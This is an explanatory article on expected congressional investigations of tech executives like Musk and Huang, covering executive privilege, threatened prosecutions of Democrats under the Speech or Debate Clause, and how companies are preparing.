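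Executive privilege, which lets a president keep some advice and deliberations confidential, would cause more delay. Trump could claim it over Musk's work at DOGE, when Musk was a government adviser. The claim would be weaker for a chief executive who lobbied Trump for a company, and weaker still for a company's internal files. To find out whether government data had reached xAI, for instance, investigators could ask xAI for records of what it received without asking what Musk told the president.

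### Objections and threats

White House spokesperson Lauren Bis has called the planned inquiries "sham investigations". Republicans can fairly point out that Democrats promised subpoenas before gathering much evidence. But Republicans have used the same powers extensively, as K&L Gates' *Congressional Investigations* (2026) noted in August, and Jordan subpoenaed some of the same companies.

The administration has also raised the possibility of prosecuting Democrats. Scharf wrote that their threats "may cross the line into blatant criminality", and Blanche has refused to rule out charges over them. On November 15 Aaron Reitz, the US attorney for the Southern District of Texas, sent Warren a letter telling her to preserve records of her congressional oversight. He cited, among other things, her questions to technology executives about tax breaks for AI. He accused her of being eager to use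 her gavel "like a tomahawk" and called the letter his "first arrow shot". Slotkin and Blumenthal had already received similar letters.

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause would be a major obstacle to a prosecution. It protects members of Congress from legal liability for their legislative acts, which the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 include issuing subpoenas. While in the minority, Democrats have mostly been limited to informal letters, for which the protection is less certain, and press statements, which it does not cover. Reitz's threats may therefore carry more legal risk for them now than after the committees begin issuing subpoenas. The threats also make it harder to imagine the same department prosecuting an executive who defied Warren.

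Musk vowed to retaliate after reports that Democrats might investigate Tesla, SpaceX and his work at DOGE, according to Fox Business' *Musk warns Dems he will retaliate*. He wrote on X, "Live by the sword, die by the sword."

### Company preparations

Other companies have been more cautious. Basu reported that some companies that had courted Trump were hiring Democratic lobbyists and had begun to push back against the administration. These companies have to rebuild relations with Democrats without provoking a president who controls federal contracts and tariffs.

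The law firm Wiley advised technology companies to prepare for investigations whichever party won. Law firms earn fees from such work, so they have an interest in making the danger sound serious. But their advice also explains why subpoenas can matter even if nobody enforces them. Holland & Knight (2024), another law firm, considers publicity committees' most effective tool, ahead of their formal powers.

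Publicity affects some executives more than others. Musk controls his companies and already has poor relations with Democrats, so he may have little to lose from a public fight. Huang's company, Nvidia, depends on export rules that Congress can rewrite, and some Republicans who would help rewrite them are as angry as the Democrats. Huang therefore has more reason than Musk to cooperate, even though Trump's Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute either of them for refusing.
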